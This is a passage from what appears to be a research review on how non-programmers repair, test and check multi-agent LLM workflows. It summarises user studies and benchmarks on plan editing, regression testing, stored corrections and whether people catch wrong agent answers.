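Twelve people with programming experience edited stories, code and simple drawings with DirectGPT and with a copy of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-3.5-turbo. An edit took 56 seconds on average with DirectGPT and nearly two minutes with the ChatGPT copy. With DirectGPT, participants also needed about half as many prompts (1.9 against 3.7), and each prompt averaged 6 words instead of 20. For changes that affected everything, such as putting a story into the future tense, they typed a prompt without selecting anything.

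Newer models follow instructions much better, so the speed gain may be smaller today. DirectGPT also gave the model the text around the selection, whereas AMBIPOM's targeted feedback leaves out the rest of the plan.

Kim and colleagues tested graph edits in a pilot of AIPOM, AMBIPOM's predecessor. Nine people from their research laboratory, all with experience of language models, each reviewed 12 flawed plans for school maths problems. When participants corrected a graph directly, they made only some of the changes and the model made the rest.

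| Plan shown as | Correction made by | Faulty plans accepted | Correct answers afterwards | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Typing | 22% | 81% | 174 seconds |
| Graph | Typing | 11% | 86% | 150 seconds |
| Graph | Editing the graph | 0% | 89% | 155 seconds |

The graph may have helped people notice faults, but the pilot provides almost no evidence that editing it works better than typing. The last two accuracy figures differ by one plan, with 36 plans in each row. Participants also never saw the revised plans, so they could not correct the model's mistakes.

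### How 13 people repaired plans with AMBIPOM

He and colleagues recruited 13 people from a US industry research laboratory. All used language models at least daily, so they had much more experience with them than most non-programmers. Each person answered eight questions, such as how much profit a renovated house made, how far apart two basketball players were born, or how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Every question came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to fix any errors and produce the answer.

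Participants worked on four questions with a basic version of AMBIPOM, which offered only manual edits and full replans. For the other four, they used an advanced version that added targeted feedback, merging and splitting.

Participants did slightly better with the basic version. They answered 71% of questions correctly with it (37 of 52) and 64% with the advanced version (33 of 52), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their plans scored 2.90 out of 3 for completeness with the basic version and 2.81 with the advanced one. The extra tools didn't visibly improve quality or save time. Participants took a little over eight minutes per question with both versions, and they made about 50% more separate edits with the advanced one.

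The extra tools did make the work feel easier. Participants rated each kind of editing on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version and method | Mental effort | Result matched intention |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: full replan | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Basic: manual graph edits | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Advanced: full replan or targeted feedback | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Advanced: manual or assisted graph edits | 3.9 | 6.2 |

In both versions, typing took less effort but graph edits came closer to what people wanted. People rated assisted merge and split the easiest to use (6.0) and manual editing in the same version the least easy (5.2).

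### Effort, control and risk

Participants chose between the tools by weighing effort against control and the risk of damaging the plan. One described editing by hand as "know what will happen but more effort". Another compared a full replan to "rolling a dice" and avoided it because they feared it would "blow up" the plan. Assisted merge and split fell between the two, because the model did the tedious part but only within the selected steps.

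Overall, five participants preferred assisted edits, four preferred targeted feedback and four preferred full replans. None preferred manual editing, but participants regularly returned to it for small repairs. They usually typed a request for a broad change, fixed the details by hand and ran the plan again. Most inspected the plan before running it, but three ran it early and used the failures to work out what to change.

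Of the 178 messages participants sent to the planner, 169 specified a change, such as splitting a node or using the output of a particular step. The other nine only described a problem, as a parent might by writing "the child price looks wrong", and left the solution to the model. So these users had usually worked out the repair before they typed.

Typed feedback can be much less effective when it is vague. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o faulty plans with either a detailed or a vague instruction for fixing them. When a plan for a long calculation assigned the wrong agent to a step, the repaired plan gave the right answer 74% of the time if the instruction named the step, but only 54% if it just asked for a correct agent. For simple word problems, the wording made almost no difference to this repair (95% versus 94%).

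### Checking declines during a session

Some AMBIPOM participants became less rigorous during the session. At first they often redid a calculation or opened a step's trace, but in the second half they accepted answers that looked plausible. He et al. attribute this to fatigue, which is believable because sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. However, they did not count checks, so the size of the decline is unknown.

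They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, and call the combination a "trust-fatigue paradox". But the two ratings came from different questions. Before the study, participants rated how much they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated how much they had trusted the merge and split buttons to make appropriate changes. Someone can doubt a chatbot's facts and still trust it to split a step in two, so these figures do not establish that trust grew.

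*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, which suggest that people also check a system's work less after it has done well. One person stopped checking once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Others checked less when they were in a hurry. In the study that followed, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily noticed errors that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident.

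*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

A full replan can change any step, so the user has to reread the entire plan. Late in a long session, a manual edit is a better choice because it leaves only one change to check.

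### How well the model revises a plan

He and colleagues also tested the model's revisions without users. They damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to create 1,150 broken ones. For example, they might delete the step that finds the pass prices, then instruct the model to add a step that finds them. They could then compare each revised plan with the original.

The researchers ran the revised plans only for the arithmetic problems, which made up 250 of the 1,150 cases. The table gives the percentage that produced the right answer. In the last column, the model listed graph edits for the software to apply instead of rewriting the plan.

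| Repair needed | Full replan | Targeted feedback | Targeted feedback, whole plan visible | Model-generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86 | 13 | 38 | 27 |
| Reword a step | 86 | 90 | 88 | 91 |
| Assign a different agent | 86 | 80 | 72 | 86 |
| Merge two steps in a row | 86 | 86 | 90 | 37 |
| Merge two parallel steps | 76 | 2 | 40 | 17 |
| Average | 84.0 | 54.5 | 65.7 | 55.3 |

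Targeted feedback works better for simple repairs than the averages suggest. It did about as well as a full replan when a step only needed rewording, and it failed mainly when the repair involved several connections. In the museum plan, for instance, merging the two price searches would create a node that has to feed both node 3 and node 4. Letting the model see the whole plan helped with such repairs, but a full replan was still much better.

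The 55% average for model-generated edits is too high because it excludes 53 of the 250 cases, in which the model listed an edit that the software could not carry out. Counting those cases as failures lowers the average to about 44%. Each edit in a series depends on the ones before it, so one early mistake can spoil the rest.

Participants liked the merge button, but it gave the right answer for none of the merges between parallel steps, compared with 86% of those between consecutive steps. The arithmetic problems included no splits, so the benchmark did not measure how often an assisted split leads to a correct answer.

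With connections fixed, as usual, targeted feedback left every step outside the selection unchanged. Full replans also left 97 to 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the repair, so participants may have overestimated the risk of unwanted changes. But the benchmark's instructions named the exact nodes to change, and a full replan based on vaguer feedback, such as "the child price looks wrong", could well alter more.

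### Why the benchmark does not measure manual edits

The 55% for model-generated edits measures how often the model chose the right edits, not the success rate of graph editing. In a manual edit, the person chooses the changes and the software applies them exactly, so any remaining mistake in the edit is the person's. No people took part in the benchmark, so it cannot show how often they would choose correctly.

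In tests by Kim and colleagues, editing the graph directly repaired 100% of plans that had an extra step, a wrong agent, or a missing or extra arrow. But the edits were made by a program that already knew the correct ones, so the result confirms that the right edit works without showing whether a person would find it.

The test of missing steps is more informative because the model had to finish the repair. With GPT-4o, a partial edit, in which a node was added by hand and the model connected it, gave the right answer for 94% of simple word problems, compared with 71% for a detailed typed instruction. For long calculations, the typed instruction did better, with 20% correct compared with 11% for the partial edit. So a partial edit can help the model, but not when the plan has many connections to restore.

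In both benchmarks, researchers planted faults one at a time. He et al. also collected 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced on its own, many with several faults. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, act as the user, writing the feedback and, where necessary, selecting the faulty steps. Full replans led to 20 correct answers, compared with one for targeted feedback. Deciding which steps to select seems to be a large part of the difficulty, at least for a model in that role.

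Newer planners make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans out of 200, compared with 28 for GPT-4o-mini. Users of current systems will probably spend less time reconnecting nodes and more time correcting wrong values and assumptions, such as the invented ticket price. Neither benchmark tested for this kind of error.

*Inherit-MAS* (2026), which studies workflows that a program revises automatically, also provides evidence against always preferring the smallest edit. Edits that affected only part of a workflow needed less computation because the program could reuse earlier results, but they were not reliably better. Of the 158 changes that improved performance on two sets of tasks, only 45 affected just part of the workflow.

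### When people can both type and edit directly

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches, and a combination of them, in a tool for making maps. Its 18 participants included 12 professional data journalists. Half were expert programmers, and the other half had little or no experience with JavaScript, the language behind the maps. Many in the second group knew a great deal about maps, so they resembled non-programmers who know their task well and might correct an agent workflow.

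Each participant had up to 30 minutes to reproduce a published newspaper map with each of three tools. The first had only menus, sliders and buttons. The second added a box for typed requests, which a model turned into the same edits the buttons make. The third was GitHub Copilot running GPT-5, where participants could only ask for code in words.

| Tool | Completed the map | Median time | Workload (0–20) |
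|---|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Both | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Typed requests only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min | 10.0 |

Participants who had both options made only 6% of their edits through typed requests, and some never typed one. Their slower time with both options may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the difference included zero, but the text box showed no sign of speeding people up on this task.

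Participants typed requests mainly for repetitive work. One participant styled the map layer for one election by hand, then asked the model to make another election's layer match. The model missed three settings, which the participant corrected by hand. Others typed a request when they could not find the right control. Many gave up on typing after the model failed, sometimes just once.

Participants did not always spot the model's mistakes when they saw the result. One expert asked for a map coloured by the Democrats' lead, but the model coloured it by total votes instead. The map looked plausible, so the expert didn't notice.

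The poor result for typed requests is partly out of date. In July 2026, the researchers gave the same three tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Opus 4.8. It completed two without further help and the third after two corrections from a researcher. The runs took about 7 to 21 minutes, still longer than the typical participant took with menus.

These findings carry over to agent workflows only in part. Every participant had used mapping or drawing software, so menus and sliders were familiar. A map also changes the moment someone moves a slider, whereas the effect of rewording node 1 appears only after the agent runs again and may differ from run to run. Overwriting a ticket price is the closest match to adjusting a map, much closer than rewriting an agent's instructions, because the person knows the correct value and can see it in place.

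A different experiment favoured typing. In *Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs*, Shahriari, Ragan and Ruiz (2025) had 76 computing students edit small diagrams of the objects in a photograph, such as a person holding ski poles. Students who typed in ordinary language made significantly more changes per minute than those who clicked. The advantage was largest when they built a diagram from scratch and smaller when they corrected an existing one.

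Shahriari and colleagues subtracted the time students spent waiting for the model, about two and a half seconds per request. They also acknowledge that one typed sentence could contain several edits, while clicking required a separate action for each. But this is also a real advantage of typing, and it fits what the mapmakers did. Typing saves people effort when they want many changes at once, while editing directly is less work for a single change.

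### Matching the edit to the fault

The table below applies these results to common workflow faults. Most of the percentages come from tests in which a model revised arithmetic plans, so they are better for comparing tools than for predicting success. None of the studies tested these choices with non-programmers repairing an agent workflow.

Whenever the model edits a plan, the user should compare the old version with the new one before running it. One participant in the AMBIPOM study asked to see the differences, and He and colleagues recommend a preview with warnings about disconnected steps and mismatched inputs.

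| Fault | Edit to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong value, such as the child price of 20 | Overwrite it by hand | Indirect: mapmakers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues made 94% of their edits directly |
| A missing or extra arrow | Draw or delete it by hand | The correct edit is certain to apply; detailed typed instructions led to the right answer in 81–94% of cases with GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) |
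| A vague instruction or wrong source in one step | Reword it by hand or use targeted feedback | Rewording by targeted feedback 90% correct, by full replan 86% (He and colleagues) |
| The wrong agent for a step | Choose another by hand | Targeted feedback 80% correct, full replan 86% (He and colleagues) |
| One step that does two jobs | Assisted split, then check the arrows | Seven of 13 people preferred assisted edits for changes to the structure; accuracy not tested (He and colleagues) |
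| Two steps in a row that should be one | Assisted merge | 86% correct, the same as a full replan (He and colleagues) |
| Two parallel steps that should be one | Full replan | 76% correct; assisted merge 0% (He and colleagues) |
| A missing step | Full replan with an exact instruction | 86% correct; targeted feedback 13% (He and colleagues) |
| Several faults in different places | Full replan, then reread the whole plan | 20 of 51 plans repaired, against 1 of 51 with targeted feedback; a model played the user (He and colleagues) |
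| The same change needed in many steps | One typed request, then check each step | Indirect: faster editing of diagrams (Shahriari and colleagues) and mapmakers' use of typing for repetitive work (Ziegler and colleagues) |

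## Testing a repair and making it last

A user can reword node 1 in a few seconds to tell its agent never to guess a missing price. Testing whether the new wording works takes longer, because a language model may get the next run right by chance, and the new wording may break a case that used to work. Even a good repair can cause errors if software later applies it to a museum it doesn't suit.

### Why one good rerun proves little

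A failed workflow sometimes succeeds when rerun without changes. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged customer-service agent on 83 tasks it had failed, and it succeeded on about 12% of them. Someone who had edited a prompt between the runs would have credited the edit with those successes.

*Chronicle* (2026) gives several reasons for such differences. A model can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A website may have changed since the failure, and a step may retry more or fewer times than before.

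An agent's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It succeeded at least once on 24 of them, but all five times on only 12.

A repair that works with probability p will pass n reruns in a row with probability pⁿ. If it works half the time, it will pass three in a row one time in eight. After three successes in three reruns, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten in ten, it could still be as high as 26%. A few reruns can therefore expose a bad repair, but passing them doesn't prove that a repair is reliable.

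Someone who tests an agent repeatedly still needs to know the right answer, because the agent can make the same mistake on every run, such as inventing a child price of 20. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 combinations of a model and a hard question in which the model behaved consistently. The answer was scored as wrong in 52 of them, and about 70% of those were genuine errors.

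The other danger is a regression, where a change breaks something that used to work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents over long series of requests. Regressions made up 37 to 55% of first failures, depending on the model. When a regression broke an existing test, the agent had usually damaged something that it had itself built for an earlier request.

The same problem can occur with prompts. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that kept adding reminders to the instructions of a telephone company's service agent. The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones and cut compliance from 94.7% to 80.7%. The system's safeguard did not detect the drop because it recorded only whether each task passed within two attempts, so a task could become much less reliable and still count as a pass.

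### A test that needs no code

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the source documents change. A non-programmer can do the same on a small scale.

1. Save the case that failed, and add several that worked. Include some that the edit might affect, such as a museum with unusual ticket rules.
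2. Write down what counts as success for each case before running anything.
3. Switch off any step that sends a message or spends money. Then run the old version several times on every case, because some "working" cases may have worked only by luck.
4. Make one edit, and run the new version the same number of times.
5. Compare the counts case by case. If an earlier success now fails, undo the edit or narrow it, and run the whole set again.

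Suppose the parent uses the workflow for five attractions and adds "If the page lists no child price, stop and ask me" to node 1. These invented results show how many of three runs succeeded.

| Case | What counts as success | Old version | First edit | Narrower edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, child price missing from the page | Asks for the price | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Aquarium, all prices listed | Correct saving | 3 | 3 | 3 |
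| Zoo, all children enter free | Correct saving without asking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Castle, prices in a long table | Correct saving | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Science centre, prices vary by season | Correct saving | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 15 | | 10 | 12 | 14 |

The first edit fixes the museum and raises the total from 10 to 12, but it breaks the zoo. The zoo's page lists no child price because children don't pay, so the workflow now stops every time to prompt for one. A parent who reran only the museum, or checked only the total, would think the edit had worked. *SEAGym* (2026) also warns that when agents revise their own software, a higher final score can hide failures on tasks they used to solve.

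The zoo's change from three successes to none is probably real. If the edit had made no difference, all three successes in the six runs would have come before it only one time in 20. The castle's change from two successes to three isn't evidence of improvement, since a single lucky run could explain it.

The narrower edit reads: "If the page neither lists a child price nor says that children enter free, stop and ask me." It keeps the repair and restores the zoo result. But the testing takes 45 runs in total, and few people would start that many by hand.

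### How PROTEA runs the loop

Kawamura, Waki and Tateno (2026), in *PROTEA*, describe a tool from Sony that automates much of this work on a drawn workflow.

1. The user loads the graph and a set of test requests, with the correct final answers where they have them.
2. PROTEA runs the workflow. A language model then scores each node's output from 0 to 1 against written criteria. By default, a node passes at 0.8 and gets a warning from 0.55, and anything lower counts as a failure. The graph shows each node's status in colour, with a reason for the score.
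3. The user selects a node, and a model drafts a new prompt for it. The old and new prompts appear side by side, and the user can accept, edit or discard the draft.
4. PROTEA reruns the whole workflow on the test set and shows how the outputs and scores changed. The user can restore an earlier set of prompts if the results get worse.

People often know the correct final answer but not what each step should have produced. PROTEA has a model work backwards from the answer and propose an expected output for every node. The proposals are partly guesswork. In the museum workflow, a correct saving of 170 does not determine the child price, because a ticket price of 20 and a child pass at 30 would also give 170. PROTEA lets the user correct the proposed outputs, and someone who knows the prices should do so.

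Kawamura and colleagues tried the tool on two of Sony's internal workflows. One checked documents against dozens of rules, and its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 83.9% on a set of several dozen documents. The other recommended items in conversation, and the share of its top-five lists with at least one suitable item rose from 30% to 38%.

People wrote and approved the prompt changes in both cases, and no comparison group improved the same prompts without PROTEA, so the tool's contribution to the gains can't be separated from the rest of the process. The paper also doesn't report a test on a separate set of unseen cases or a count of previously correct cases that the changes broke. If the developers tuned the prompts to the same documents they used for scoring, accuracy on new documents could be lower.

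In a third test, PROTEA revised prompts automatically in five simple workflows. Kawamura and colleagues also ran each original workflow three times as a baseline. Four workflows improved by 0.18 to 0.61 points on the 0-to-1 scale, much more than scores varied between the baseline runs. But each workflow had only one test request, so the results don't show whether the new prompts would work on other requests.

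Six experienced developers of language-model software took part in the formative study, which was meant to guide the design. They diagnosed failures in a prepared recommendation workflow, applied or edited a suggested prompt, and checked the result. They liked seeing likely faults on the graph and comparing prompts side by side, but they wanted evidence that the model's scores were trustworthy. The study did not measure whether they fixed the workflow faster or better, and it provides no evidence about non-programmers.

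### Storing a correction for later runs

Overwriting the 20 with 30 corrects only that run, so if the family asks again next year, node 1 may invent the price again. People notice when corrections don't last. In *HierarchiCraft*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched ten people use existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel for 4 to 12 July. One agent first chose 9 to 12 July and, after a correction, 4 July to 12 August. Even when it got the dates right, users doubted that it had learned anything.

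HierarchiCraft stores corrections as methods. A method divides a task into smaller ones and has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the system may use it. The user can pick an alternative method, edit a node or describe a new method in words. The system later ranks the correction higher or lower depending on whether it succeeds and whether users approve it.

For the museum, the method would be "ask the user for the child price", with the precondition that the page neither lists one nor says that children enter free. The zoo would not meet this precondition, so the correction would not apply there. Because the precondition is explicit, the parent can also read it and object to it. Zhou and colleagues say the system improved users' understanding and confidence in a comparison, but their draft contains no data from it.

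*Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (Wolter, Haag and colleagues, 2026) describes Seedentia, a system in which users only have to edit what the agents wrote. A language model compares the text before and after the edit, infers what the user knows and stores it as short notes. The system adds these notes to the prompts for later users.

Five data visualisation researchers used Seedentia one after another to improve research questions generated from three papers. Their edits produced 46 notes. The first participant rated the initial drafts at 2.89 out of 5 on average, the fourth at 4.11 and the fifth at 3.56. The higher later ratings might mean that the notes helped, or that the later participants were easier to please. The study had no control group, and the third participant edited the most despite having 22 earlier notes.

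### When a stored correction goes to the wrong place

One Seedentia participant deleted the word "granularity" from a question, and the model inferred that this person preferred concise, direct language in questions about assessment methods. That may be right, but the participant may have objected to the word only in that sentence, and a single edit isn't enough to tell which.

The same thing could happen with the ticket price. If software sees the parent change 20 to 30, it could store any of these:

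- This museum charges 30 for a five-year-old.
- Child tickets cost 30.
- Ask when a child price is missing.

The first is true until the museum raises its prices, but the second is false at most other places. If an aquarium charges 25, the total for four visits with one paying child would be 20 too high, and the family would have no reason to suspect a correction made months earlier at a museum. The third is closest to what the parent meant, although it needs an exception for the zoo.

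Wolter and colleagues acknowledge that stored notes are largely invisible to users, and that the system cannot yet distinguish expert knowledge from personal taste. Both problems matter more when one person's corrections affect other people's work. At a minimum, the software should prompt users to specify where a correction applies and let them see, edit and delete stored notes.

Corrections usually seem to need a narrow scope. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an automatic repair loop limited a change to a particular context in 87% of cases instead of applying it everywhere. The paper also lists five well-known systems in which agents save lessons for later, none of which first tests whether a lesson breaks tasks that previously succeeded.

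Corrections can also remain in place after they are no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures and their fixes over six weeks of using AI agents to manage job applications, language study and other personal records. Some fixes caused new failures. For example, a program that kept files up to date interfered with agents working on those files.

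The study then recreated five past failures with and without their fixes, three times each, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent completed four of the tasks. In three, the failure never returned, even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent left outdated numbers in the documentation every time unless an automatic check stopped it. The evidence comes from one person's files, and only one of these tests removed a written rule in a situation where it would have mattered. Still, the advice to record which model made a rule necessary, and to test without the rule when the model changes, is sensible. All 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

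### Repair without a person

DAAF chooses the edit instead of the user. Yuan and colleagues gave it five prewritten changes to a customer-service agent, such as a different support manual or an extra instruction to verify results. For each failure, DAAF predicts which change would help. It can also leave the agent unchanged or report that it has no good answer.

DAAF learned to make these predictions from 5,280 practice runs on 220 other tasks. In each run, the researchers applied some of the changes and recorded whether the agent then passed the benchmark's official test. They then evaluated the trained DAAF on 114 new tasks. The original agent had failed 83 of these and completed 31.

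| Method | Failures repaired | Earlier successes broken | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without changes | 12% | Not reported | 29% |
| Language model chooses an edit from the trace | 36% | 19% | 48% |
| DAAF | 63% | 3% | 72% |

The language model repaired about a third of the failures but broke nearly a fifth of the tasks that had worked, so following a plausible suggestion without testing it is risky. The percentages of broken tasks are rough, since 3% of 31 tasks is one task and 19% is six. The comparison also favours DAAF, which had practised on similar tasks, while the language model had only the trace and a description of each change.

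Edits also affected one another. Only 11% made a difference on their own, compared with 31% when other edits were already in place. An edit that seems harmless may therefore start to matter after a later one, which is a good reason to keep the test cases and rerun them all after every repair.

*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a system that repairs workflows on the visual platforms non-programmers use. FlowFixer looks for the faulty node, writes a change to the workflow and screens the change before running it. It repaired 71.3% of 443 failures from Dify, Coze and n8n, compared with 59.4% for the best alternative. Without its stored lessons from past repairs, it repaired only 48.4%. This is the strongest evidence here that saved corrections help, although many of the failures came from the same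 ten applications, so past cases may have closely resembled new ones.

FlowFixer accepts a repair once the changed workflow runs successfully on the input that originally failed. The first edit to the museum workflow would pass this test, but the test would not reveal the problem with the zoo.

### Someone has to define success

DAAF could learn from thousands of runs because the benchmark included a program that marked each one as a success or a failure. A family that is planning museum visits has no such program, no set of five ready-made changes, and no safe environment for testing them. Newer models can draft the changes and a platform can provide a test mode, but neither can determine what the family would accept.

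A definition of success can also be too crude to guide a repair. In PROTEA's automatic test, the workflow for mathematical word problems scored zero both before and after the revisions. The criterion gave almost no credit for a wrong final answer, however sound the reasoning, so the score did not show whether a new prompt had brought the workflow closer to a correct answer. Kawamura and colleagues suggest giving partial credit for correct intermediate facts while keeping the exact answer as one part of the score. For the museum, the parent could award separate points for the right ticket prices, the right pass prices and the right saving.

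A non-programmer can do this work well because it requires knowledge of the task, not the software. The parent has to supply a few known correct answers and say which mistakes are tolerable. They also have to settle questions that nobody can answer by reading a trace. For example, stopping to ask for a missing price is a success if someone is at the screen, but a failure if the workflow runs overnight and the family needs the answer by morning.

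## Judging whether the final answer is right

When the museum workflow returns a saving of 130, the parent has to decide whether to believe it. They usually have no answer key and may have been doing something else while the agents worked, so errors are easy to miss. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied 31 people who tried commercial agents, and many of those using OpenAI's Operator did not notice errors when they occurred.

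The most detailed evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants caught only about half of the wrong answers in the two studies that measured this. The researchers' best interface made people faster and more confident, but did not help them catch a larger share of the wrong answers. All the participants knew something about agents, so laypeople might do worse.

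### Wrong answers with the standard trace

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, which let them edit its plans before a run. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They saw the usual full trace and could take over the browser or try again.

The pizza order was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipe list in 5 of 10 and the aquarium saving in 10 of 12. These are failure rates for the person and the agent together, so they don't show how often people overlooked an error. The aquarium task shows this more clearly. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, as node 1 does in the museum example. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

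The trace can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

Several participants looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only if something seemed unlikely.

### Three ways to summarise a finished run

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries for the second study.

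- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as nodes, with arrows for their order.
- The cited text justified the answer in a short passage. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests.

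Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished answers with each design. They could choose "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted the last option as correct for some tasks.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
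| Average time per answer | 6 min 31 s | 6 min 30 s | 8 min 45 s |

The ranking of the three designs is only suggestive, because each was tested on different tasks. One of the wrong answers in the flowchart condition was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which looks as believable as the right link. One in the specification condition was that no gym near a park in New York offered early classes, which most people would find surprising. "Insufficient information" also counted as correct for both wrong answers in the cited-text condition, but for only one wrong answer in each of the other two conditions.

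People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text. This extra checking may explain some of the specification's advantage. But participants gave a good reason for liking it: it showed what the agent had failed to find. One said the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

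### Why a sensible process persuades people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Looking at the process helps when a step is missing. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because no step had checked whether the reviewers had children. But a complete and sensible process is only weak evidence that the answer is right, since most wrong answers also come from sensible processes.

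Sensible-looking steps can be weak evidence that an answer is right, because a check is useful only if wrong answers tend to fail it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the steps look sensible in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 90% of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing sensible steps then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. Now suppose the parent instead compares the child price with the museum's price list, and the two match in 95% of the right runs but only 10% of the wrong ones. A match raises the chance from 50% to 95 / (95 + 10), or about 90%.

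Written explanations have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional model. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did clickable sources.

Seeing an AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with it, even when they know it lacks a crucial fact. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew about such a gap but agreed with the AI 81.7% of the time when they saw its reasoning at length, compared with 77.3% when they saw none.

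Showing people arguments for and against an answer may work better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
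|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that seeing the full reasoning leads people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only in part, because people accepted no more wrong answers with the reasoning than without it. Arguments for and against were the only format that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but the drop was seven percentage points, which is small for groups of this size.

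### What this means for workflow graphs

A workflow graph shows a process, so it could mislead people in the same way as the flowchart. Four finished nodes with sensible names make it look as if everything went well. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked eight participants which display would best help them check an answer, none put the flowchart first.

Supporters of graph interfaces can reply that this flowchart was only a summary for review. Its arrows showed the order of actions, not which data each step used. Participants could click some nodes to see screenshots, but they could not change a value and rerun the later steps. People can do both in an editable plan graph, so the 39% does not measure how well they check that kind of graph.

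Being able to open a node can help people catch a wrong answer, but only if they have a reason to open it, and a neat row of finished steps gives them none. In the Plan-Then-Execute experiment, people who could edit plans were no better at telling good plans from faulty ones.

There is also little evidence that showing an AI's reasoning graphically helps people judge its answers. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly when the reasoning appeared as nodes, 16 of 18 when it appeared as a timeline and 17 of 18 when it appeared as plain text. The questions were easy, however, so a better display could hardly have raised these scores.

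People have a reason to look closer at a node if it shows its result and marks any estimate, like the "child 20, estimated" label suggested earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding assumptions to a flowchart but have not tested this.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

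Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Unlike in the second study, the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The last column gives the effect size with its 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

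| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

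The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two more right answers when they used the ordinary trace.

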